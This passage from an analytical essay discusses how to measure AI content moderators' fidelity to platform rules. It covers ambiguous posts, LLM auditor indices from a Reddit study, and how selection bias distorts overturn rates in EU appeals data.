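All of these calculations assume that V(P, x) is a single verdict, but in an underdetermined case such as "Brave haircut", careful readers of the civility rule can defend either verdict. Suppose a test has 80 clear posts and 20 underdetermined ones. The moderator gets 76 of the clear posts right. It decides all 20 underdetermined posts itself and matches the majority of human reviewers on ten of them.

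| How the tester treats the 20 posts | Moderator's score |
|---|---|
| Accepts only the reviewers' majority verdict | 86% |
| Accepts either verdict | 96% |
| Accepts only a referral to a person | 76% |
| Leaves them out of the test | 95% |

The moderator's behaviour is the same in every row. A developer could move the score by 20 points just by choosing how to count.

Insisting on the majority verdict is the hardest choice to defend. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues explain part of the problem in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025). People who find two answers reasonable but must choose one may lean a different way from a model that also finds both reasonable. The tester then records a disagreement where there was none. They recommend asking people to mark every answer they find reasonable. In their test of five commercial LLMs as judges of toxicity, the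 usual method selected a model that performed 34 percent worse than the one their method selected.

*RuleSafe-VL* excludes posts for which a policy allows incompatible readings. This gives a clean measure of how well a model applies clear rules, but doesn't show how it handles unclear ones. That limitation matters less to a platform with the kind of rules Chakrabarti and colleagues describe, black-and-white codes that leave frontline reviewers almost no discretion.

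Reddit has a different view of unclear rules. O'Herlihy and Català (2026), in *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, write as Reddit employees and call ambiguity a deliberate feature that lets rules cover new situations. They would accept any verdict the rules can support. A second model, acting as an auditor, reads the post, the rules and the decision, and classes the decision as clearly supported, arguably supported or unsupported. It also records whether the rules could support the opposite decision. That gives two measures:

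defensibility index = supported decisions, clearly or arguably ÷ all decisions

ambiguity index = decisions whose opposite the rules could also support ÷ all decisions

On a random sample of 26,902 model decisions about Reddit content, the defensibility index was 92.3 percent, while the model's F1 against the human moderators' decisions was 45.7 percent. O'Herlihy and Català attribute the gap to measuring agreement, but much of it may arise because the defensibility index, like plain accuracy, counts approvals of harmless posts as successes, while F1 leaves them out.

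The researchers' better evidence comes from posts that moderators removed and the model approved. The auditor rated 79.8 percent of those approvals defensible. In about 6 percent of cases, it rated a decision that the model and the moderators agreed on as unsupported by the rules. These results depend on the reliability of the auditor, a small Google model. Its ratings correlated fairly well (0.66) with those of 121 people, but on only 30 cases. When the researchers ran it 1,000 times on each of 100 contested cases, its answer on whether the rules supported the decision was unstable in 44.

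The auditor showed that some apparent ambiguity comes from leaving out part of the policy. It reviewed 37,286 decisions from the community r/AskReddit under three versions of the same rules. The ambiguity index was 18.2 percent with only the rules' titles, 8.8 percent with short descriptions added, and 7.4 percent with the full text, including examples and exceptions. A tester should therefore give readers the whole policy before deciding that a post is underdetermined, and should settle the accepted verdicts before running the moderator. Otherwise it is too easy to excuse a mistake by calling the post unclear.

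Accepting either verdict is reasonable when the verdict has only minor effects, such as changing the order of comments on a page. But it allows a moderator to keep one "Brave haircut" comment and remove the next, so the site should use the same posts to test whether the moderator treats similar comments alike. Requiring a referral makes more sense when the penalty is removal or suspension. A moderator could pass that test by referring everything, so the site should report the score with the share of clear posts that the moderator refers.

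O'Herlihy and Català propose referring whole communities, rather than individual posts, to human reviewers. Enforcement would be automatic only in communities with a defensibility index of at least 90 percent and an ambiguity index of at most 15 percent. Communities with 78.6 percent of the decisions in the study's data would qualify, and people would review the rest. Reddit had not deployed the scheme at the time of writing. The scheme is simple to run, but it would leave comments like "Brave haircut" to the model in any community where such comments are uncommon.

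### Appeals as an outside check

All the measures so far rely on a tester who chooses the posts and supplies the correct verdicts, but appeals bring in somebody else's judgment. In the EU, users can take a platform's decision to an independent dispute body, whose decisions don't bind the platform. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers such disputes from April 2025 to March 2026. The centre's reviewers check whether the platform's decision was consistent with its own policies, including any exceptions that refer to human rights, so an overturned decision is close to a failure of policy fidelity.

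| Platform | Removals overturned | Decisions to leave content up overturned |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 55% of 341 | 55% of 599 |
| Instagram | 47% of 167 | 71% of 770 |
| TikTok | 49% of 83 | 63% of 564 |
| YouTube | No figure | 53% of 227 |

Reviewers overturned 59 percent of the decisions in cases where they saw the content. One case concerned a photographer in Czechia whose nude picture Facebook had removed even though the nipples were blurred, as Meta's rules require. Meta later restored it.

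Another 7,378 decisions, 72 percent of the total, went to the user by default because the platform didn't send the content. Most of these concerned suspended accounts. Counting them would raise the overturn rate to 88 percent, but they show only that platforms didn't cooperate.

Even the 59 percent is nothing like an error rate, because people choose which decisions to appeal. Let e be the share of a platform's decisions that are wrong, a the share of wrong decisions that people appeal, and b the share of right decisions that they appeal. If the reviewers never make mistakes, then:

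overturn rate = ea ÷ (ea + (1 − e)b)

Suppose a platform makes a million decisions and gets 1 percent wrong. Users appeal 500 of the 10,000 wrong decisions (5 percent) and 495 of the 990,000 right ones (0.05 percent). Reviewers overturn about half of the appeals, although the platform was right 99 percent of the time. If more users with weak cases started to appeal, the overturn rate would fall without any improvement in moderation.

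The centre's data show that the rate at which reviewers overturn platforms depends heavily on who complains. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech or work on digital safety and the media submitted over 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about content left up, nearly half the total. They were looking for posts that broke the rules, and reviewers overturned the platform in 68 percent of their cases. The rate was 84 percent for the Slovak group digiQ and 64 percent for the Polish association NEVER AGAIN. Instagram's rate of 71 percent may therefore reflect which groups reported posts there, and in which languages, as much as the quality of its moderation.

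Platforms' internal appeals have a lower reversal rate than outside review. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms reversed about 30 percent of the 165 million decisions that users contested through their internal systems. Outside reviewers may be stricter with platforms than platforms are with themselves, or they may see stronger cases, but we can't tell which from the two rates.

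To measure fidelity from appeals, a platform would also have to send the same reviewers a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed. Without that sample, appeals can still show the platform where to look for errors. Most of digiQ's disputes involved hate speech in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that the platforms had never assessed. A platform that noticed such a cluster could draw a random sample of Slovak posts and measure its moderator's recall on them.
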